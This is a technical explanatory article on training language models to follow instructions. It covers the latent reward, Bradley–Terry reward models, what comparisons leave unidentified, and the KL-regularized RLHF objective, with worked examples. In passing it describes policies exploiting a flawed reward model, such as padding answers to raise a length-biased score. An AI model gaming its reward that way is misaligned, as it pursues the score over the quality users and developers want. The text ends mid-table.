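# Instruction following as a training objective for large language models: the latent reward and how models are trained on it

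## What is the instruction-following task, and why is its reward called latent?

Instruction following is the task of answering a request written in ordinary language with text that the person who made the request would judge to be good. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text, most of it from the internet. This alone does not make them reliable at answering requests, so developers train them further. Researchers usually state the goal of this further training as maximising a score for how good each response is. Nobody can observe that score, so researchers estimate it from people's judgements and train the model on the estimate. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI brought to wide attention in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement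 Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF as one part of a larger process that also includes imitating good answers and training on problems whose solutions a program can check.

### Continuing a text and answering a request

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

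$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}P(w_k\mid w_1,\dots,w_{k-1})$$

Training raises the probability the model assigns to the texts in a very large collection. A model with only this training is called a base model. It generates text from a given opening by repeatedly sampling the next token from its distribution and appending it.

Nothing in this procedure marks the opening tokens as a request, so a base model may continue a request instead of answering it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, gives an example from GPT-3, a base model. Given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences," GPT-3 continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and then similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a sensible prediction, since a line like that on a web page may well come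 from a list of exercises. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios that GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage" (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022). Given the same prompt, InstructGPT wrote that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth.

The base model fails here because its training objective rewards a likely continuation, which is only sometimes a useful answer, not because it lacks information about the moon landing. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that describes InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) got clearly better responses from GPT-3 by putting well-chosen examples before the request. OpenAI therefore suggested that InstructGPT's further training "unlocks" abilities the base model already has, and noted that this training used less than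 2% of the computation and data of the original training.

### The formal task

The user's text is the instruction, $x$, and the text the model returns is the response, $y$. A language model assigns a probability to every response to every instruction. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each conditional on the instruction and the tokens before it. The model, viewed as this distribution over responses, is called a policy and written $\pi(y\mid x)$. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

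Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator for research on learning from human feedback, state the task in one sentence's worth of symbols. There is a set $\mathcal X$ of instructions and a set $\mathcal Y$ of responses. The model receives $x\in\mathcal X$ and draws a response $y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)$. An unobserved human reward function judges the quality of that response:

$$R:\mathcal X\times\mathcal Y\to\mathbb R$$

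$R$ takes an instruction and a response and returns a real number that is higher for better responses. The aim is to train a policy whose responses get high values of $R$.

Statisticians call a variable latent when they assume it exists, cannot measure it, and infer it from things they can measure. $R$ is latent because no program computes it and people cannot simply report it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, found that human judges struggled to give consistent, fine-grained absolute scores. The judges could say which of several texts was best, and researchers can infer $R$ from these choices using a statistical assumption such as the Bradley–Terry model.

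The terminology varies between papers, and "reward model" can mislead because it has two meanings. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, describe the same task but say that "some latent reward model" judges the responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, had already used that phrase for a function, $r^*$, "which we do not have access to". Both papers also use "reward model" for a neural network that researchers train and can run. It is safer to call the hidden function the latent reward and use "reward model" only for the network.

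People supply two kinds of data about the task. A demonstration is a pair $(x,y)$ in which a person has written $y$ to show what a good response looks like. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a base model to imitate demonstrations by minimising

$$-\sum_i \log \pi(y_i\mid x_i).$$

This is the loss from the original training, applied to new data. Lambert explains that the sum usually excludes the instruction's tokens, so the model learns to write responses rather than users' questions. $R$ affects training only through the skill of whoever wrote the demonstrations, since it isn't in the formula. A comparison is a record $(x,y_0,y_1,z)$, where $y_0$ and $y_1$ are two responses to the same instruction and $z$ marks the one a person judged better. Dubois and colleagues assume that the better response has the higher $R$, but allow that the judgement may be noisy.

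For example, a model might be given the instruction "Explain in one sentence why the sky is blue" and have three possible responses.

| Response | What it contains | Latent reward $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | One correct sentence: air scatters blue sunlight far more than red, so blue light reaches the eye from all over the sky | 2 |
| B | A correct explanation that runs to a long paragraph, with wavelengths, molecules and sunsets | 1 |
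| C | One wrong sentence: the sky reflects the colour of the sea | 0 |

The values of $R$ in this example are assumed. In practice, a developer would see the three texts and perhaps a few people's choices between them, but not the values in the right-hand column.

The objective averages $R$ over the instructions users send, with distribution $\mathcal D$, and over the responses the policy draws:

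$$J(\pi)=\sum_{x\in\mathcal X}\mathcal D(x)\sum_{y\in\mathcal Y}\pi(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$$

Here $\mathcal D(x)$ is the probability that the next instruction is $x$, and the average $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected reward.

Suppose that the sky instruction is the only one, and that a policy writes A with probability 0.2, B with 0.5 and C with 0.3. Its expected reward is $0.2\times2+0.5\times1+0.3\times0=0.9$. Training that moved these probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would raise the expected reward to 1.5. The maximum is 2, which the policy reaches when it always writes A. If a second sentence were also worth 2, the policy could reach the maximum by writing either one or any mixture of the two. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) stress this point in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. A mathematics problem can have millions of acceptable written solutions, and a model needs to produce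 only one of them. Under this objective, the model gets no extra reward for matching the mixture of solutions an expert would write.

Instruction following is usually formulated as a reinforcement learning problem with a single step. The policy receives an instruction from $\mathcal D$ and returns a whole response, the response gets its reward, and the episode ends. The next instruction comes from $\mathcal D$ regardless of what the model wrote. Reinforcement learning problems normally have many steps. For example, when an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, each push changes the situation in which it must choose the next. Single-step problems are called bandits, after the slot machine, where one pull brings one payout. They are called "contextual" bandits when the player sees some information, here the instruction, before pulling. Ouyang and colleagues describe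 the set-up for InstructGPT this way.

One could instead treat each token as an action. In Joshi and colleagues' description of this approach, the state is the instruction plus the tokens written so far, each new token determines the next state, and the reward typically comes only at the end. They prefer to treat the whole response as one action because, with deterministic transitions and a single final reward, the token-by-token description adds little for their purposes. This still leaves a practical difficulty, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes as sparse feedback. Response B may open with a perfect sentence and then ramble, but its reward of 1 applies to the whole paragraph and doesn't show where the fault is. The single-step description also fits long conversations poorly, because one reply shapes the next request. Lambert notes that researchers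 can model such conversations as problems with a longer horizon.

### Latent reward, reward model and win rate

Papers on this subject report several kinds of numbers that are easy to confuse. The latent reward $R$ is the reward that defines the task. A reward model, $r$, is a trained network that takes an instruction and a response and outputs an estimate of $R$. Training uses $r$ because it can score millions of responses without anyone reading them, but its estimates can be wrong. If the people who supplied the comparisons tended to favour long answers, a reward model might score B above A, and a policy trained on it would learn to write paragraphs, which would raise its score under $r$ while lowering $J(\pi)$.

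The win rate is used for evaluation. It is the share of instructions on which a judge, either a person or another language model, prefers the tested model's response to one from a fixed reference model. Dubois and colleagues, for example, used 805 instructions from five public test sets and a pool of 13 simulated judges, each a commercial language model with its own prompt.

A win rate therefore depends on the judge, the reference model and the instructions as well as on the model under test. Lang and colleagues report that GPT-4 won 79.0% of AlpacaFarm's comparisons against text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, with simulated judges and 69.8% with human ones. They also report that, with simulated judges and other instructions, its win rate was 74.0% on a set of 100 and 85.0% on a set of 80. Rankings of methods were more stable than the win rates themselves. When Dubois and colleagues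 compared methods trained and judged in simulation with the same methods trained and judged by people, the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.98. Win rates from one set-up can therefore still separate good methods from bad, though a single figure such as 55% means little without its judge and reference model.

Even with a flawless judge, the win rate would not measure the objective, expected reward, because a win counts the same whatever its margin. In the sky example, suppose the reference model always writes A, and the judge always picks the response with the higher $R$ and splits ties evenly. A model that always writes B has an expected reward of 1 and a win rate of zero. A model that writes A 40% of the time and the falsehood C the other 60% has a higher win rate, 20%, but a lower expected reward, 0.8.

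Having the same people supply the training data and judge the result is another hazard, which Ziegler and colleagues called "perilous". A good result then shows that the policy has fitted those people's judgements, including any quirks introduced by how they worked. The judgements may still not capture what the researchers care about.

### What the formulation takes for granted

Writing $R(x,y)$ as a real number assumes that any two responses to an instruction can be ranked, which requires settling every trade-off between them. The table above ranks a correct answer that ignores the length limit above a wrong one that respects it. Someone chose that order, but the number alone doesn't show that a choice was made. The labelers for InstructGPT, contractors who judged its outputs, also recorded overall quality, invented facts, broken constraints and several kinds of harmful content as separate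 entries on a form, whereas the reward is a single number.

The notation also leaves out who is judging. $R$ depends only on $x$ and $y$, as if one judge with fixed standards made every comparison. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and they point out that a labeler who reads only the prompt may misjudge what its author meant. The labelers also prioritized helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Strictly, those priorities define two different functions $R$. Some researchers doubt that one function can represent many people at all.

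The objective also depends on $\mathcal D$, the distribution of instructions. Averaging over $\mathcal D$ gives common instructions more weight, so a policy can score well while handling rare requests badly. A different mix of users would call for a different policy. InstructGPT's instructions came mostly from customers trying out earlier versions of the model in OpenAI's web interface. Requests to generate text made up 45.6% of them, and classification requests 3.5%.

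### The older meaning of instruction tuning

That mix of requests matters because "instruction tuning" has had two meanings in the literature. It now commonly means SFT on instructions and good responses of any kind, often as preparation for RLHF. In 2021, Wei, Bosma and colleagues used it more narrowly in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, to mean training on existing public datasets from language research, rewritten as instructions. They gathered 62 datasets for tasks such as translation, sentiment classification and reading comprehension, and wrote ten templates for each to turn a row of labelled data into a request with a known answer. They grouped the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, trained a 137-billion-parameter model on all but the cluster being tested, and repeated this for other clusters. The resulting model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets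 when neither model saw worked examples in the prompt. Training without the written instructions gave substantially worse results on unseen tasks, so FLAN's performance depended partly on the wording of the requests.

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) did much the same with a model called T0, using prompts written by 36 contributors. T0 matched or exceeded GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, though it was about a sixteenth of the size. The researchers measured accuracy. For questions with fixed options, they took the option the model rated most probable as its answer and checked it against the dataset's label.

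In their survey *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023) define the task in this tradition by a dataset that consists of inputs, outputs, and a template that expresses the task or connects the two. When the output is a label, this is a special case of the formal task above, with a reward $R$ that is 1 if the response matches the stored label and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then the accuracy, as Joshi and colleagues observe for any reward that takes only those two values. This $R$ is not latent, since anyone with the dataset can compute it. The sky instruction might enter such a dataset as a multiple-choice question, and the demand for a single sentence would be lost.

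Ouyang and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in practice. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples of FLAN's data, separately did the same with T0's, and compared both models with a version of GPT-3 that had undergone SFT on demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts. All three had learned by imitation, so the main difference was the data. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, labelers preferred the FLAN version to the SFT model 29.8% of the time and the T0 version to the SFT model 26.8% of the time. The SFT model had an advantage because its demonstrations and the test prompts came largely from the same source, and the result would not carry over to a test of, say, reading comprehension. Still, it shows that skill at tasks with an answer key transfers only partly to what those customers asked for. Ouyang and colleagues put classification and question answering at about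 18% of the customers' use and open-ended generation and brainstorming at about 57%, and concluded that the broadest instruction-following model would train on both types of data.

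## How can a hidden reward be learned from comparisons?

Most requests have no reference answer, so developers estimate the latent reward $R$ from people's judgements. RLHF mostly uses comparisons of responses rather than scores, and even unlimited comparisons would leave some features of $R$ unknown.

### Why annotators compare responses

Scores seem to provide more information than comparisons, because scoring two responses also ranks them, whereas comparing them yields only one of two answers. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this reasoning in seven experiments, each with 100 subjects, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each experiment, some subjects gave a number, such as the distance between two cities, and the others only said which of two numbers was larger. The researchers then converted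 the first group's numbers into rankings and counted mistakes in the same way for both groups.

Direct comparisons had fewer errors than the converted numbers in all seven experiments. On city distances, they were wrong 17% of the time, against 46% for the converted numbers, and the median subject finished in 84 seconds instead of 305. The gap was much smaller for product taglines, the task most like judging a chatbot's responses. Taglines have no correct score, so the researchers counted disagreements between subjects, and found 29% for comparisons and 31% for scores. They think comparisons did better overall because people don't compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. They still recommend comparisons only when the noise in them is low enough to make up for each answer giving less information.

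Scores also depend on how each person uses the scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 only 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time. Comparisons avoid this problem because annotators don't have to use a scale.

Comparisons differ from individual scores in more than noise. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected ratings of responses shown one at a time and side by side, and the two sets of ratings implied inconsistent rankings on 58% of 500 comparisons. The study attributes this to annotators attending to different qualities in the two situations. A reward learned from comparisons may therefore favour whatever stands out when two responses are next to each other.

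### From a fixed worth to a probability

Turning choices into numbers requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one comes from random utility theory, in which each option has a fixed worth and every judgement adds noise to it. Given two responses $y_1$ and $y_0$ to an instruction $x$, the judge picks $y_1$ when

$$R(x,y_1)+\varepsilon_1 > R(x,y_0)+\varepsilon_0.$$

The noise terms $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_0$ vary from one judgement to the next, while $R$ stays the same. They might represent careless reading. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes a version in which they represent the leanings of whichever annotator is given the pair.

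The probability of each choice depends on the reward difference, $\Delta=R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_0)$, and on the distribution of the noise. Suppose that the two noise terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below $t$ is $F(t)=\exp(-e^{-t})$. The judge picks $y_1$ when $\varepsilon_0<\Delta+\varepsilon_1$. Averaging over $\varepsilon_1$, with the substitution $u=e^{-t}$, gives

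$$P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}F(\Delta+t)\,F'(t)\,dt=\int_0^\infty e^{-u(1+e^{-\Delta})}\,du=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. The function on the right is the logistic function, $\sigma(\Delta)$, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape and equals one half when the two rewards are equal. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the model to train simulated robots and game-playing agents. They compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. If the noise is Gaussian instead, the same argument gives the older Thurstone model, which has a very similar curve.

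In the sky example, A (a correct sentence), B (a correct but rambling paragraph) and C (a false sentence) had rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The model predicts these choices:

| Comparison | Reward difference | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 0.73 |
| B over C | 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 0.73 |
| A over C | 2 | 7.39 to 1 | 0.88 |

The odds of choosing A over C must equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C, so rewards cannot fit every pattern of choices. For example, if judges chose A over B and B over C 73% of the time each, but A over C only 60% of the time, no three rewards would fit.

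A researcher who sees only the probabilities can work backwards, because the reward difference is the logarithm of the odds:

$$\Delta=\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

A probability of 0.73 gives 0.99 and a probability of 0.88 gives 1.99, matching the original differences of 1 and 2 apart from rounding. The calculation works only because the judges sometimes disagree. If they never made a mistake, A would beat B every time, and the data would show the order of the responses but not the distances between them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noisy comparisons of this kind carry more information about the reward than noiseless ones, but they warn that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

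With limited data the estimates are rough. If 73 of 100 judges prefer A to B, a 95% confidence interval for the reward difference runs from about 0.6 to 1.5. Large differences are harder to measure, since differences of 5 and 8 correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.9997, which can hardly be distinguished with 100 judgements. If all 100 judges preferred A, the best-fitting difference would be infinite. For a fixed set of items, *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the classical condition for avoiding infinite estimates, which is that a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other.

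### The reward model's loss

Developers rarely have 100 judgements of one pair. They usually have one judgement each of many thousands of pairs, and they look for the single function $r$ that makes all those judgements most probable. Let $y_i^+$ be the response that the annotator preferred in comparison $i$, and $y_i^-$ the other one. If the judgements are independent, the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to all $N$ of them is

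$$\prod_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Reversing its sign and dividing by $N$ gives a loss for training to minimise:

$$L(r)=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

Suppose an annotator preferred A to B. A reward model that gives both the same score has a loss of 0.69 on this comparison. The loss falls to 0.31 if the model scores A higher by 1, and rises to 1.31 if it scores B higher by 1. Each training step widens the gap between the two scores in proportion to $1-\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$, the probability that the model gave to B being preferred. This factor is 0.27 when the model scores A higher by 1 and 0.73 when it scores B higher by 1, so the model learns most from the comparisons it predicted worst.

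Minimizing the loss also recovers the right reward difference when people disagree. If 73% of a large group prefer A, the average loss for a score difference $d$ is $-0.73\log\sigma(d)-0.27\log\sigma(-d)$. This is lowest when $\sigma(d)=0.73$, so $d$ is about 1. If $d$ were larger, the loss from the 27% who chose B would rise by more than the loss from the other 73% would fall.

The same loss works with other forms of data. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking is a set of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues let people declare a tie, which they counted as half a vote for each option, and discarded pairs that people called incomparable. They also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the better option is obvious. This assumption lowers the probability that a person chooses A over C from 0.88 to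 0.84 and caps every probability at 0.95.

### The network behind the score

In practice, $r$ is a language model with one part replaced. For each token, a language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, which summarises that token and those before it. The model's output layer converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next-token probabilities. To make a reward model, developers remove the output layer and substitute one that returns a single number:

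$$r(x,y)=w^\top\phi(x,y)$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is usually the hidden state at the last token of the response, and $w$ is a list of weights of the same length. This length is 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), so the new layer is tiny compared with the model's roughly seven billion parameters. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes this design as the standard recipe, in which training and use ignore the outputs at all earlier tokens. The last token is a natural choice because only its hidden state can depend on the whole response.

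During training, the same network scores both responses in a comparison. The computer subtracts one score from the other, calculates the loss from the difference and adjusts the weights throughout the network, not just in the new layer.

Sharing one network also makes it possible to learn from so few judgements of each response. The classical Bradley–Terry model estimates a separate strength for every competitor. This suits Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, which had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models in the data that Sun and colleagues cite. In a typical dataset for a reward model, each response appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ comparisons, while estimating $N$ separate strengths would take on the order of $N\log N$. A network instead learns weights that apply to all responses. If people keep choosing concise answers over rambling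 ones, it can give a high score to a concise answer that nobody has judged.

If $\phi$ is fixed, finding $w$ is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Sun and colleagues prove that in the more general case, where a simple neural network takes fixed features as input, the estimated reward differences converge on the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that the true reward varies smoothly with the features. It does not cover training the whole language model, which is what developers usually do.

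### What comparisons cannot reveal

The loss contains only differences between the scores of two responses to the same instruction. Adding 100 to the rewards of A, B and C leaves those differences, and so the probabilities, unchanged. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out that the same is true of any amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the instruction. If a reward model gives A a score of 2 and a poem written for another user a score of 5, the comparisons give no reason to think the poem is the better response. The relative level of the two scores comes from how the network happens to generalise. A developer who discarded every response below a fixed score could therefore discard good answers to some instructions and keep bad answers to others.

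Sun and colleagues suggest asking annotators to compare responses to different instructions, which would tie these levels together. They also expect annotators to make fewer mistakes this way, because such responses tend to differ more in quality. In their simulations, these comparisons produced better reward models, especially when the responses to a single instruction were very similar. However, the simulated annotators were reward models, which can score any response, while a person may not know how to decide whether a poem is better than an explanation of the sky.

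Comparisons also cannot separate the scale of the reward from the noisiness of the judge. With a noise scale $s$, the Bradley–Terry probability becomes

$$P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_0)}{s}\right).$$

Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with $s=1$ give the same choice probabilities as rewards of 20, 10 and 0 with $s=10$. Comparisons alone therefore can't separate the size of the reward differences from the carelessness of the judges. Researchers normally set $s$ to 1, which makes the noise the unit of measurement. A reward difference of 1 then means that people choose the higher-reward response 73% of the time.

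Extra information can fix the scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a model that estimates each response's noise as well as its reward, in which case comparisons alone determine neither the level nor the scale. The paper proposes also learning how likely each response is to exceed each of two fixed quality thresholds. With Gaussian noise, the probability of exceeding a threshold $\tau$ is $\Phi((r-\tau)/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $r$ is the reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Two thresholds therefore give two equations, which can be solved for $r$ and $s$. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that comparisons with known margins, in fixed units of reward, can also determine the scale. A single such comparison is never enough, but two or more for the same instruction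 can be.

### Which gaps matter for the policy

Skalse and colleagues offer a general test for ambiguities of this kind. An ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Here the intended use is to find the policy with the highest expected reward. Suppose that the learned reward is $aR(x,y)+c(x)$, with the wrong scale $a>0$ and an arbitrary constant for each instruction. The expected reward under this estimate is

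$$\sum_x\mathcal D(x)\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\big[aR(x,y)+c(x)\big]=aJ(\pi)+\sum_x\mathcal D(x)\,c(x).$$

The last term is the same for every policy, and multiplying $J(\pi)$ by a positive number doesn't change which policy maximizes it, so the best policy is the same as under $R$. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) use theorems from Skalse and colleagues to draw the same conclusion for problems with many steps, provided that the judges can see everything relevant to the reward.

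The scale does matter if training also rewards variety. Suppose the objective includes a bonus for the policy's randomness, or entropy, with a weight of 1. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{R}$, so A, B and C have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the rewards double to 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Adding a constant to all three rewards would not change the probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove corresponding results for policies of this type in general. The KL penalty in RLHF creates the same sensitivity to scale, so developers have to choose its weight to suit the reward model's scale.

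The order of the responses alone doesn't always show which policy earns more reward. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 put A, B and C in the same order as rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0, and always writing A is best in both cases. But suppose the choice is between a policy that always writes B and one that writes A 60% of the time and C 40%. The mixed policy earns an average of 1.2 with either set of rewards, which is more than the 1 that B earns with the first set but less than the 1.9 it earns with the second.

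Similar trade-offs arise between instructions, because one network answers all of them and improving its answer to one may worsen its answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine one model that corrects a dangerous medical error and another that improves the style of two other answers. The second wins two of the three comparisons, although the medical correction is worth far more. They prove that no algorithm given only the winners of comparisons can always find the best available model.

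The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of an improvement from how often people choose it, but Whitfill and Slocum argue that frequency is a poor measure of importance. Nearly everyone would choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so the model would treat the two improvements as equally large. The two researchers instead asked five labelers how much they would pay for the better response, across more than 25,000 pairs, which took roughly 6–10% longer per pair than a plain comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted the amounts for new pairs with 56% less squared error than one trained on comparisons. The argument about frequency doesn't depend on this test, which favours the model trained on amounts because those are what it had to predict. Some of the gap may also come from units, since comparisons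 don't fix the scale of the reward.

### Alternatives to Bradley–Terry

Sun and colleagues question whether a reward model needs the Bradley–Terry assumption. They argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, which is a weaker requirement than predicting how often people will choose each one. They propose a simpler method that treats the two responses in each pair separately. It labels every preferred response "won" and every rejected one "lost", then trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label of a single response. The reward is the log-odds that the classifier assigns to "won".

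They compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and two public datasets of conversations. Existing reward models simulated the annotators, with error rates from 5% to 38%. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as errors became more common, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The simulated errors followed exactly the pattern that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so a mismatch in the noise can't explain why it did worse at higher error rates. Human error rates are probably in the range where the classifiers did better. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which would mean that about 16% of their labels were wrong if each labeler erred independently at the same rate.

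But the test also suited the classifiers because it used only the order of the rewards. Sun and colleagues had each reward model select the best of 500 responses to an instruction. Reinforcement learning uses the sizes of the rewards too, and the choice between B and a mixture of A and C shows that the right order may not be enough. A classifier also doesn't adjust for the strength of a response's opponents. If A had been compared only with excellent responses and C only with terrible ones, A might have lost more often and received the lower score. The Bradley–Terry model makes this adjustment, as chess ratings do.

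Liu, Shi and Sun describe a more radical group of alternatives, which take the probability of preference as basic and do not assume that a reward lies behind it. These methods can handle preferences that go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no assignment of rewards can reproduce. One general version, due to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, draws $y$ from the policy and $y'$ from the reference policy, and maximises the average of

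$$\Psi\big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)$$

minus a KL penalty, where $\Psi$ is a function that never decreases. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model is true, the best policy is the same as in standard RLHF. If $\Psi(q)=q$, the objective is simply the probability of beating the reference policy. The choice matters most when people are nearly unanimous. Raising the probability of a win from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds but only 0.009 to the probability, so a policy trained on log-odds has much more to gain from responses that already win almost every time. The two objectives can disagree even when the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example with three responses in which, once there are limits on the available policies, the one with the highest expected reward is not the one most likely to win.

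## How does a learned reward change what the model writes?

Developers use a reward model $r$ to score the language model's responses, and train the language model's policy $\pi$ to make high-scoring responses more probable. They also keep the policy close to the model it started from, because $r$ only estimates the latent reward and is most likely to be wrong on text unlike anything people compared.

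### Reward minus a cost for moving

RLHF usually puts both aims in one objective:

$$\max_\pi\ \sum_x\mathcal D(x)\left[\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the expected reward, with the learned $r$ in place of the latent $R$. The second is the KL penalty. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it:

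$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the reference policy writes the three sky responses, A (correct), B (correct but rambling) and C (false), with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. A policy that always writes A has a divergence of $\log(1/0.2)=1.61$. A policy that never writes C but keeps A and B in their old proportions has a divergence of $\log(1/0.7)=0.36$. The divergence is an average over the trained policy's own responses, so it is large when that policy often writes something the reference policy rarely writes, and infinite when it writes something the reference policy never writes.

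The objective subtracts $\beta$ units of reward for each unit of divergence from the reference policy. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and $\beta=1$, always writing A scores $2-1.61=0.39$, which is less than the 0.9 from leaving the reference policy unchanged. With $\beta=0.5$, always writing A scores 1.20, which is more than 0.9. Ziegler and colleagues either fixed $\beta$ or adjusted it during training to hold the divergence at a chosen level. According to Lambert, most current implementations fix it. InstructGPT's objective also included a term that rewarded predicting ordinary text.

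Liu, Shi and Sun explain the penalty mainly as protection against a faulty reward model, because a policy trained without it may find and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The penalty also keeps responses varied. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that without the penalty, the best policy writes the single highest-scoring response every time.

### The best policy in closed form

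If the policy could be any distribution at all, the objective would have an exact solution. Each instruction can then have its own best distribution, so it is enough to solve the problem for one $x$. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

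The denominator on the right would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective for this instruction then becomes

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the policy. The first term is never positive and equals zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. This policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

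For the sky instruction with $\beta=1$, the multipliers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Multiplying the original probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 by these gives 1.48, 1.36 and 0.30, which sum to $Z=3.14$. Dividing by $Z$ gives new probabilities of 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10.

| | Reward | Reference policy | Best at $\beta=2$ | Best at $\beta=1$ | Best at $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct sentence | 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
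| B: correct but rambling | 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
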